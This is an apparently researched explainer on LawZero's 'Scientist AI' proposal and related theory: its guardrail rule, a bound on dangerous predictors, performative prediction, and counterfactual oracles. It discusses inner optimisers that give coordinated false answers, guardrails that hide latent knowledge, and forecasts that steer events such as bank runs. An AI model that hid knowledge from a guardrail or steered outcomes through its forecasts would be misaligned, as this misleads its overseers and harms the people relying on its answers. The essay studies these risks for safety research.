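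The Explainer also helps when the system answers questions. If a user asks whether the drug prevents strokes (y), the Explainer might propose z, "the drug lowers blood pressure". With made-up values of 0.8 for z, 0.5 for y if z is true and 0.1 for y if z is false, the answer is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

The real system would average over several sets of proposals, and it could show them to the user as an explanation. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer, which generates the proposals, need not be trustworthy, because the predictor judges each statement the Explainer produces. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks a powerful prover. The comparison is good for false statements, which the predictor can reject, but weaker for omissions, because the predictor can't judge a consideration that the Explainer never proposes,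 even if it would change the answer.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the format loses no predictive power in principle, because one can recover a language model's output by asking for the probability of statements such as "the next word of this document is *cat*". They call this an engineering requirement and have not verified that any current training method meets it.

### The guardrail rule

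In the third stage, the scaffold decides whether to release the predictor's answer. The designers first describe a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to inspect or shut down the system. For each candidate answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how probable H would be if it released the answer and how probable H would be if it stayed silent. It compares the two on the scale of log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

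added risk = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | nothing released)

If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the scaffold outputs "noprediction".

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this number leads to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. LawZero does not state the chance of harm if the number is withheld. If that were 1%, releasing the number would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, adding 3.7 on the log-odds scale. With α set to 1, the scaffold would withhold any answer that multiplies the odds by about 2.7 or more, but it would still answer a question about tomorrow's rain.

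This rule depends on consequences by design. A person has written its criterion in code that others can audit, and the criterion is not used to train the predictor. Bengio and colleagues concede that choosing H is very hard, and that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. They can accept a weaker definition because H is used only in the guardrail and the safety analysis, and nothing in training optimises against it.

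The rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice, which it would not be if a doctor were waiting for advice in an emergency. It also applies to only one answer at a time. If each of a hundred answers added 0.05 to the log-odds of harm and the effects accumulated, each would stay below a threshold of 0.1, but together they would multiply the odds of harm by about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would keep the total added risk below a limit called A_safe. They leave open how to divide that limit among individual answers.

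Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two further restrictions for a public version. Users could ask questions only in the factual form, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents. The second is meant to block questions such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. Taken literally, it would also block questions about how patients, voters or markets will respond to a policy.

### Shuffling the future

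The rule that training must never favour a predictor because of what its deployed answers would cause also has a formal version, which describes a symmetry. Consider every complete history the world might have, each with a prior probability. A shuffle, σ, exchanges histories that share the same past, in a way that leaves all the prior probabilities unchanged. Turning every future coin toss from heads to tails and from tails to heads is a simple example. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the shuffled version of it. An objective is consequence-invariant if

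J(σQ) = J(Q) for every shuffle σ.

A training process is consequence-invariant if it is just as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

Suppose a developer has two equally accurate predictors and keeps the one whose published answers led to heads. After a shuffle that swaps heads and tails, the developer would keep the other predictor for the same reason, so this selection fails the test. The posterior passes because Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the recorded data, and a shuffle changes neither. Bengio and colleagues require only that training add no new preference. The half-trained predictor can be asymmetric, since a network with random weights makes lopsided errors from the start.

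They illustrate the symmetry with a random walk. A marker sits on a line of whole numbers and moves one step right or left each turn. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and the announcement influences the step. As long as the announced number lies between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Every announcement in that range is therefore accurate, and a demand for accuracy alone would allow the predictor to push the marker wherever it liked. (Predictions that affect themselves in this way raise further problems of their own.)

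A mirror-image shuffle exchanges right and left. For a consequence-invariant predictor this gives

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z).

To steer the marker to +5 from everywhere, a predictor would have to favour the right at every position below 5, for example by announcing 0.75 at both position 3 and position −3. No invariant predictor can do this, because the equation requires a predictor that announces 0.75 at position 3 to announce 0.25 at position −3. An invariant predictor can steer the marker to 0, because announcing 0.25 at position 3 and 0.75 at position −3 satisfies the equation. The shuffle exchanges each position with its mirror image, so it leaves 0 in place.

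The equation also permits a predictor that pulls the marker to +5 from the right half of the line and to −5 from the left half. The symmetry helps if harm depends on which side the marker reaches, but not if any large distance from the centre is harmful. In a second example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point. No position on the circle is special, and the symmetry rules out steering the marker to any of them.

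Outside such examples, the protection this gives depends on how many equally probable counterparts a harmful outcome has, and on whether the predictor's query language can describe them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. The counterpart of a coin landing heads is easy to name, but it is much less clear what the counterpart would be for a laboratory's decision to keep the system running. Bengio and colleagues also say that the symmetry is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain rule against rewarding consequences still needs study.

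### The bound

Consequence-invariance removes any reward for causing harm, but training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The main theorem of the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with permanent silence.

The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss J, so that all the members of a band are about equally far from the posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, counted among networks with random initial weights. C is a limit on enrichment, the factor by which training may multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. At every training step,

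P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and training multiplied the fraction by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C times the initial fraction, and therefore at most C × R. The overall probability of danger is a weighted average of these fractions, so it cannot exceed C × R either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is only algebra once the premise about enrichment is assumed. The bound is useful only if C × R is small. If training concentrated on exactly the dangerous members of a band, C could be 1/R or more, and the bound would allow a probability of 1.

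Their case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually damage a hundred healthy users. For each user, the predictor would have to misjudge about a hundred dangerous replies as safe, for a total of about 10,000 errors in the same direction. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all of them occurring would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

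That figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A network uses the same weights for every conversation, so one faulty concept can affect thousands of answers. If 1% of networks in a band treated gentle flattery as harmless, that flaw alone might produce all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous fraction would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that the number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but the theorem doesn't provide another value of R.

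The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards danger. The optimiser does respond to other features of a network, such as its gradients and the curvature of the loss around it. C could be large only if these features happened to indicate which predictors are dangerous. The proposed test is whether, among networks with similar loss, such features predict a stand-in for dangerous behaviour.

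### A worked case with 1,000 dimensions

An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a geometric reason to expect danger to be rare. In its simplest version, a predictor's error is an arrow of fixed length in a space of d dimensions, where each dimension is an independent way of being wrong. Only m of the dimensions matter for the harm in question. A predictor is dangerous if these dimensions contain at least a share v of the arrow's squared length. If the arrow points in a random direction, the average share is r = m/d, and for any v above r,

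P(share ≥ v) ≤ exp(−(d/2) × D), where D = v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r)).

With 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to harm, r = 0.01. A danger threshold of 0.5 means that half of the squared error must fall in that 1% of the dimensions. D is then 0.5 ln 50 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.614, and multiplying by 500 gives a bound of about e^−807. With a threshold of 0.02, D falls to about 0.0039 and the bound rises to e^−1.96, or about 0.14.

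| Danger threshold v | Upper bound on the dangerous fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | e^−807, about 10^−350 |
| 0.1 | about 4 × 10^−32 |
| 0.05 | about 10^−9 |
| 0.02 | about 0.14 |

The exact probability in this geometry is about 0.03, and 0.14 is an upper limit. Even at 0.03, about one predictor in 30 would be dangerous. Every row of the table has the same number of dimensions and the same number of harmful dimensions. The rows differ only in how strongly the errors must concentrate before they cause harm, and nobody has measured that for any real harm.

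Bengio and colleagues expect astronomically more than 1,000 dimensions, because a predictor can answer so many questions, and this would make the bound much smaller. With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them relevant to harm, even a threshold of 0.02 gives a bound of about e^−1957. However, the bound depends only on the number of independent directions of error. If one change to the weights alters a million answers together, those answers add about one dimension. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the argument. The bound can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which networks vary easily with little change in loss.

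The more general formula drops the assumption of a random direction and adds three corrections to the exponent. These account for the number of error patterns that could cause the harm, for an initialisation that favours some of them, and for training that makes them more likely. With a threshold of 0.05, the starting bound is about one in a billion. If there are 1,000 harmful patterns, initialisation makes them 148 times as likely, and training multiplies their likelihood by another 2,981, the bound rises to about 0.48. These three factors are invented, and no measurements of them are available.

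### Measuring the two numbers

Bengio and colleagues write that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many networks from random starts, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous behaviour. Finding many dangerous predictors in one narrow band of loss would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it, since the search might have missed them.

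Even the search is harder than it sounds, because R refers to networks that have not been trained. A randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss, so the members of a low-loss band are too rare to collect by ordinary sampling. The paper mentions methods from statistical physics that might reach them.

A commenter under the announcement of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues had already described essentially the same thought experiment. Instead of training a network, one could draw random weights repeatedly until the loss happened to be low. The commenter did not think people would consider this safer than ordinary training. R is an upper bound on the chance that this procedure yields a dangerous predictor, so the commenter had identified the theorem's least certain premise, but offered no evidence about R's value.

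For readers who doubt the premise about enrichment, the 2026 paper offers a simpler result. If training continues until the predictor matches the posterior, the deployed system becomes as safe as an honest predictor behind the guardrail. This result does not need C or R, but it still assumes that the predictor reaches that match and that honest answers keep the total risk below A_safe. It is close to the 2025 guarantee, and it does not cover the predictors a developer would have earlier in training.

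### What the theorem excludes

Bengio and colleagues restrict the theorem to one risk, a predictor that acquires goals of its own. They exclude the following:

- **Misuse.** Someone may deliberately use honest answers to cause harm. The guardrail may withhold some of them, but the theorem gives no guarantee about it.
- **Honest error.** A predictor may make scattered mistakes because it lacks data or computing power. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so a poison that no record hints at would look safe both to the guardrail and in the proof.
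- **Agents built on the predictor.** A scaffold may use honest probabilities to choose actions.
- **Several predictors interacting.** The bound is for one predictor, and the authors leave open whether it still holds when two or more affect each other.

They also set aside hostile queries, and a prior or dataset that someone has rigged to make even the correct posterior steer events.

In its publicity release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero goes further than the paper, claiming that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", though it also lists the main exclusions. The claim is reasonable in a narrow sense, since a predictor that moves closer to the posterior has less room for coordinated false answers. But it does not show that the predictor would be as useful as an unrestricted system. The guardrail withholds some correct answers, and releasing an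 answer takes up to three predictions, where an unguarded system needs one. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Bengio described the design's requirements as sufficient to make its predictions non-agentic. They may be, but it is not yet known whether anyone can meet them.

### Hidden optimisers and hidden knowledge

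Training a network for one task may produce an inner optimiser, a search process inside its weights that pursues a different goal. This possibility is the most direct threat to the claim that a predictor trained without regard to consequences will have no goals. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that their method rules it out. They argue that an inner optimiser can cause serious harm only by producing a coordinated set of false answers, and the theorem covers any such set, whatever mechanism produces it.

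This is a fair answer to the objection that the theorem overlooks inner optimisers, but it makes the argument depend entirely on R. Ten thousand separate errors are unlikely to line up by chance, but a single inner optimiser could easily align them. The risk therefore depends on how many low-loss networks contain such an optimiser, which the geometry of random vectors cannot tell us.

The training loss might not reveal an inner optimiser either. The paper requires safety-related questions to carry a non-negligible share of the weight in training. Suppose they carry 1%, and an inner optimiser falsifies its answers to one in a thousand of them. The false answers then carry a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, so the average loss would barely change unless each answer was extremely wrong.

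A related objection is that a network may use knowledge it cannot put into words, which is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A guardrail might internally represent that a program contains a trap and still output a low probability of harm. The Explainer is a partial remedy because it has to write its reasons as statements. The predictor assigns each statement a probability, and those probabilities feed into the answer. Training penalises an explanation that does not support its conclusion, because it violates the rules of probability. Bengio and colleagues admit that this works only for knowledge the network can express in language. Any other knowledge could do harm only by producing coordinated false answers, so they rely on R here too.

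Another commenter on the 2025 proposal pointed out that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, each with its own consistent set of answers. A superintelligent system could choose among them for reasons of its own, and people might not be able to tell. This cannot happen at the exact optimum, because the posterior gives each model a fixed weight and combines their predictions. But a real predictor does not reach the optimum, and nobody can compute the posterior to check which models the predictor favors.

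### Acting on the answers

Some critics doubted that a system would remain non-agentic once people used it. One commenter argued that a system is an agent if people act on its advice at all, such as by carrying out experiments it suggests. Another replied that a powerful agent selects outputs to bring about an outcome, so its advice would change if it expected people to do the opposite of what it recommended. An oracle that answers according to truth would say the same thing either way, leaving aside self-fulfilling prophecies. That distinction seems right for the predictor, but not for the system around it. In a third comment's example, someone asks an oracle which code to put into a robot and then runs the code unread.

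A commenter in the same discussion, who distinguished their own views from Bengio's, ranked training methods by how likely they are to produce an agent. At the top is a system trained over several years to raise a company's share price, with many actions and observations every second. Reinforcement learning on language models ranks many steps lower, because the attempts are shorter and less connected to the outside world. At the bottom are objectives that depend directly on the output and not on what it causes. The commenter thought an agent was almost certain at the top and much less likely at the bottom, though accidents were possible there too.

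Another participant accepted the scale but said that training at the bottom of it may need more computation to reach the same ability, such as the ability to cure cancer, and that more computation may itself make agency more likely. Someone who needs a certain level of ability would have to weigh these two effects against each other. The participant suspected that the net effect might depend on which ability is needed, and was unsure whether anyone could work it out without experiments. The theorem does not make this comparison, because it bounds the risk of one training process and does not cover how capable the resulting predictor will be.

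*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, makes the objection from capability more directly, arguing that observation alone cannot reveal causes. If two things occur together, either may cause the other, or a third may cause both, and distinguishing these cases takes prior assumptions or an experiment. The author concludes that a laboratory whose system never acts would fall behind those that let their AI explore. A commenter answers that useful assumptions are easy to find, for instance that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The author replies that such a system would only be indexing human knowledge.

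The objection overstates the limits on what a predictor can learn. A fixed dataset can include the results of millions of past experiments, and the 2026 design represents causes explicitly rather than relying on correlations alone. The objection is stronger for new science, where nobody has run the decisive experiment yet. Bengio and colleagues assume that the data will eventually reveal everything about causes that observable facts can reveal. They would let the surrounding scaffold search for information and use tools, which makes the scaffold's choices part of the tradeoff.

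### No working predictor yet

Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scales. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured the design papers and a study of whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, but no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. The organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (10 November 2026).

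As an experiment before the full system is built, Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model on contextualized data with their objective. The theorem would not cover the resulting model, because it would have started from ordinary text. The experiment could still show whether contextualization makes a model's answers more honest, and comparing the result with the same model after conventional training would give a first measurement of any loss of accuracy.

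## Theory of predictions that change what they predict

In the random walk that Bengio and colleagues use as an illustration, the predictor's announcements influence where the marker goes next. Many ordinary forecasts also influence what they predict. A lender that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads. A prediction is self-affecting if its publication changes the chance that it comes true. Researchers call this performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020) by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. A system that can only report probabilities may therefore still steer events, and the direction depends partly on how its developers train it and how they choose what to announce.

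### Announcements that make themselves true

For a forecast of a single yes-or-no event, let q be the announced probability and f(q) the actual probability once people have reacted to the announcement. A fixed point is a value of q for which

f(q) = q.

Let f give the probability of an event after a forecast of it is announced. A forecast is accurate if it is a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal. If f jumps, there may be none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the announced probability of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing prevents the outbreak. After a forecast of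 0.9, officials act and there is no large outbreak. After a forecast of 0.1, they don't act and the outbreak happens, so both forecasts are wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues apply the idea to whole models and separate two properties. A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces, so a developer who retrains on those data gets the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

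A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2q when a forecaster announces q as the probability of heads. Announcing 0.75 is stable because the true chance is then also 0.75, and the expected squared error is 0.1875. If the forecaster announces 0.83 instead, the true chance is only about 0.77, but the expected squared error falls to about 0.183 because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

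### A forecast that ruins a bank

Suppose depositors read a predictor's estimate of the risk that their bank will fail this year. If the announced risk is below 0.3, they leave their money in and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it is 0.3 or higher, so many withdraw that the bank fails with probability 0.98. Both 0.05 and 0.98 are fixed points, since either estimate is correct if the predictor announces it.

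If the true probability is p, the expected squared error of announcing q is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second how inaccurate the announcement is.

| Announced risk | Actual risk | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0700 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.2500 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |

The announcement with the lowest error is the one that makes the bank fail. Suppose a newspaper tries one version of a predictor on a hundred such banks and a second version on another hundred, then keeps the more accurate one. It will most likely keep the version whose forecasts caused about 98 failures and drop the one whose forecasts were followed by about five. The newspaper's selection favors the harmful forecasts even if neither version has a goal.

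Ordinary retraining, by contrast, fits the predictor to past results without comparing them with what another announcement would have caused. If the early announcements are below 0.3, about 5% of banks fail, and the retrained predictor announces 0.05 and stays there. If the early announcements are higher, perhaps because the first data came from a panic, retraining settles on 0.98. Retraining does not search for easy predictions, but an unlucky starting point can still lead it to cause bank failures.

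### What scoring rules can achieve

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the probability they announced and what then happened. It is strictly proper if only an honest report earns the highest expected score, assuming the report doesn't affect the outcome. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic loss used to pretrain language models. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the report does affect the outcome. It counts a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the forecaster's beliefs once the report has been made.

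They prove that every strictly proper rule can fail, even when there is only one fixed point and the world dampens the forecast's influence. Under mild assumptions about how people's responses vary, the best-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point, excluding announcements of complete certainty. A small misstatement at a fixed point reduces accuracy very little, because the error term is the square of a small number. But it moves the outcome by an amount roughly proportional to its size, and a misstatement in one of the two directions makes the outcome more predictable.

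Their own bank example has a smooth response,

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An honest announcement of 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09. The announcement with the lowest error is 1, a certain bank run. The run then happens with probability 0.946, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but its expected error is only 0.054.

For squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring announcement and the actual probability is at most the slope of f times the announcement's distance from 0.5. If a ten-point rise in the announcement raises the true probability by two points, the gap cannot exceed ten points. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, with two outcomes, special scoring rules can make the gap arbitrarily small. However, these rules must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others,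 which would make them a poor way to train a network. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

A rule that removes the inaccuracy doesn't remove the steering, because when a yes-or-no question has several fixed points, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. In the first bank example, the forecast of 0.98 is completely accurate by this standard.

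Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated responses to forecasts, each with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities, each treated as a list of five numbers, averaged 0.10. The effect therefore also occurs outside contrived cases, but randomly generated responses don't show how strongly real people react to forecasts.

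Another approach is to ask conditional questions. In the epidemic example, the forecaster could say how likely an outbreak is with distancing and how likely it is without. Both questions have correct answers that don't depend on the forecast, but the forecaster can still influence which action people take. Suppose one treatment works with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first treatment and an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first treatment only a 0.2 chance, the doctor picks the second and the expected error falls to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the lie because the first treatment is never tried. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules cannot prevent this in general.

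They propose subtracting an estimate of p(1 − p), so that the score depends only on inaccuracy. Both of the bank's fixed points would then score zero, and training would not favor failure. But the estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a bank fails or survives only once. Pooling the results of many banks would help if depositors at all of them reacted alike.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) scores two or more predictors against each other. When there are two, each receives its own score minus the other's. A more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the decision toward one. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities and that their reports are in equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing its report alone. A third repair is to reward the predictor according to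 how well the user's decision turns out. This aligns the predictor's interests with the user's, but it gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, which the strategy is supposed to avoid.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the connection between the answer and the reward. Their counterfactual oracle works in episodes:

1. A user asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer o.
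2. With some small probability, an erasure occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.

The oracle's reward depends on its answer only when nobody reads it. The highest-scoring answer is therefore E[F | erasure], the expected value of F if the answer stays hidden. The oracle gains nothing by persuading or frightening its readers, provided it cannot manipulate the automatic system.

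The main drawback is a shortage of training data. If 1% of episodes end in erasure, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scored answers, and users get no answer in those cases. They also cannot ask a second oracle an erased question, because the first might predict that they will and base its answer on a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automatic system must also be able to check the outcome. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to be prepared to test it even when the oracle's answer stays hidden.

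The answers can also become wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts that were kept hidden. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but it would also have raised the company's profit by 75%.

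Armstrong and O'Rourke also discuss a simpler restriction, which is to allow an oracle only a short list of possible answers. Even then, answering "yes" to the question "Will this bank fail?" could start a run on the bank.

### Predicting a world without the answer

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures occur only in the model of the world that the system uses to compute its answer. The system works out what would happen if nobody read the answer, and people then read it every time. This avoids the wasted questions, but it also removes the hidden answers whose outcomes could show whether the calculation was right. The system has to infer what would happen without its advice, using data from a world where people increasingly follow it.

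For warnings, the resulting inaccuracy may be welcome. A forecast that an outbreak will be large unless someone acts is useful because officials can then act to prevent it. For the bank, the effect depends on how likely it is to fail without a forecast. If that probability is 0.05, the system announces 0.05 and the risk stays there. But if depositors are already nervous, the risk without a forecast might be 0.35, even though a reassuring forecast would still bring it down to 0.05. The system then announces 0.35, and the bank almost certainly fails. The system had no incentive to cause a run, but it caused one by announcing a probability that would have been accurate only if depositors had not seen it.

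### Treating the announcement as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to take its own influence into account. It must answer questions of the form "if we announce q, how likely is y?", where the announcement is an intervention, something imposed on the world from outside. No signal from the predicted effects may flow back through the announcement to change the predictor. Code outside the predictor then looks for an announcement that satisfies

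q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)).

Here Q is the predictor's probability, x is the context, and "do" marks the intervention. For the bank, the predictor would give failure a 0.05 chance after any announcement below 0.3 and a 0.98 chance after any other. The code would find both fixed points and have to choose one.

Whoever writes the code therefore makes this choice. Bengio and colleagues require "explicit, audited criteria" and suggest choosing the safer fixed point, but they do not supply a complete rule or name an auditor. If the designers define harm only as the loss of human control over AI, a failed bank may count as no more harmful than a sound one. An obvious tie-breaker, the smaller expected error, would then select 0.98. If the definition includes bank failures, the code announces 0.05 because doing so makes the bank less likely to fail. That choice is sensible, but it is also an action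 chosen for its consequences. As with the guardrail, people can at least read the rule and object to it.

Some choices between forecasts have no safer option. Suppose two companies offer rival payment systems, and whichever company the forecast favours attracts the customers and survives. Any rule for choosing between the two forecasts then also determines which company survives. The AI could decline to answer, but people who knew the rule might draw conclusions from its silence.

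If no fixed point exists, Bengio and colleagues would let the code choose an announcement that comes close to minimising the mismatch between the two sides of the equation. In the epidemic example, announcing 0.5 brings no distancing and a certain outbreak, so the mismatch is 0.5. Announcing 0.51 triggers distancing and prevents the outbreak, so the mismatch is 0.51. Unless the guardrail stopped it, the rule would select 0.5 and allow the outbreak because the mismatch is 0.01 smaller.

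The method also takes more computation. Trying every whole percentage from 1 to 99 takes 99 predictions, while an ordinary forecast takes one. With five possible outcomes, there are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 percentage points among them. The code could instead start from a guess and update it repeatedly, but then which fixed point it finds may depend on the guess.

All of this requires the predictor to know how people will react. If depositors in fact panic at any announcement above 0.04, an announcement of 0.05 ruins the bank. Before the system is in use, there will be few records of how people respond to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is not clear how much these would reveal about a bank panic.

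Another risk is that the predictor itself learns to search for consistent answers. The forum post *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that an oracle may optimise outcomes to find fixed points, even when its training blocks the signal from those outcomes. Keeping the search in outside code makes it easier to inspect, but a second search could still develop inside the network.

### From ideal forecasters to trained networks

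The theorems about scoring rules describe a forecaster that knows how the world will respond to each possible announcement and picks the one with the best expected score. A network trained on a fixed dataset need not behave this way, because its loss doesn't depend on the effects of its answers. Hudson lists several ways it might come to do so anyway. It could learn an internal search for high-scoring answers. It could learn from historical data to aim at accuracy, then keep doing so once it can influence events. Selection outside the training run could also favour forecasters that steer events, as when customers leave a forecasting firm for a rival with a better record. Consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of selection by the laboratory, but not by its customers. The theorems don't establish how likely any of these routes is.

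Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, and if small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the data. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, and when depositors panic at a threshold, a small change to the model can cause a large change in the data.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the condition on how people respond. It studies no-regret learners, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer draws at random from the models such a learner has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, even when a small change in the model can make responses jump. With a response like the epidemic's, a model retrained only on the latest result alternates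 between 0 and 1 forever, but retraining on the whole history brings the announcements close to one half.

This is good evidence against runaway feedback in simple learners. But the guarantee for gradient descent requires a convex loss, so it does not carry over to large networks. Stability also does not favour the better outcome for the bank, since a predictor that always announces 0.98 is as stable as one that always announces 0.05.

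## Theory of what is lost when a system cannot choose its next step

A predictor like the one Bengio and colleagues propose learns from a fixed dataset and answers the questions it is given. It does not decide which experiment to run or which document to read next. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this restriction makes an AI system worse at both acting and inference.

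Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse in other ways, because people want outcomes more than advice. A driver using Google Maps, for example, would rather get there without driving. A tool also leaves the last step to a person, who is slow and expensive.

The less obvious argument, about inference, is that a system that selects its own data should learn more from the same amount, because some data are much more informative than others. Gwern finds such choices at every level of machine learning. Attention mechanisms concentrate a network's computation on part of the input. Other methods spend more steps on hard inputs, select training examples, search for better network designs or run experiments. In one example, engineers record a robot arm's random movements, hoping to learn from them how to grip an object. Gripping takes a long, finely tuned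 sequence of movements, so the recordings would probably contain no successes. But an arm that keeps varying its best attempt so far can make progress.

If this is right, the restriction would make the system less accurate as well as less convenient. It would also weaken the guardrail, because the predictor would have less information than the agents it is supposed to check.

### The superset proof

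Gwern offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except to communicate. Call a complete rule for what to do in every situation a policy. Every policy open to a tool is also open to an agent, so

best value over agent policies ≥ best value over tool policies.

This is correct about the best policies that exist, but a developer gets the policy that training finds. Gwern's next sentence adds the missing condition that the agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and must operate long enough for its gains to make up for what it lost while learning.

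Suppose a tool answers 90% of medical questions correctly from what it already knows. An agent with the same knowledge can also choose to search the web first, but nobody knows beforehand whether this helps. Searching actually lowers accuracy to 80%, because many of the pages are misleading. The agent needs about 200 attempts with each method to tell 80% from 90% with reasonable confidence, so it gives about 20 extra wrong answers before it learns to stop searching. This hardly matters over a million questions, but over 400 the agent gets 85% right and the tool gets 90%.

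Learning when to decline is harder still if a bad action destroys something the agent cannot restore, or if the harm never affects the score it learns from. A larger set of policies also takes longer to search. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train, but expects them to perform better in the end. This concession is important because capability cost compares systems with the same data and computation. The proof shows that a restriction cannot improve a perfectly trained system, but it does not show how much capability a real system loses, or whether it loses any.

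### Halving an interval

The clearest gains come from active learning, in which, as Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, explains, an algorithm chooses the data from which it learns and so may need fewer labelled examples. Suppose a drug starts to work at some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and each test shows only whether one particular dose works. A researcher tests 0.5. If that dose works, the threshold is below it, so the next test is at 0.25, and otherwise it is at 0.75. After k tests the threshold lies in an interval of length

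1/2^k.

A researcher who chooses each dose after seeing the previous result can halve the range containing the threshold with every test, so ten tests locate the threshold to one part in 1,024. With n doses drawn at random, the gap around the threshold shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, and the same precision takes about 1,000 tests. Spacing the doses evenly hardly helps, since cutting the range into 1,000 parts takes 999 doses. Almost all of the reduction in tests comes from using each result to choose the next dose.

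The saving can largely disappear when the positive examples fill an interval instead of everything above a threshold, a case Dasgupta considers in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*. If the drug works only in a narrow window that covers a thousandth of the range, each failed test rules out one small region, and finding the window can take about 1,000 tests, whatever their order. Once a test succeeds, repeatedly halving the remaining range finds each edge in about ten more tests. A window that covers a tenth of the range takes about ten random tests to hit, so the whole search takes about 30.

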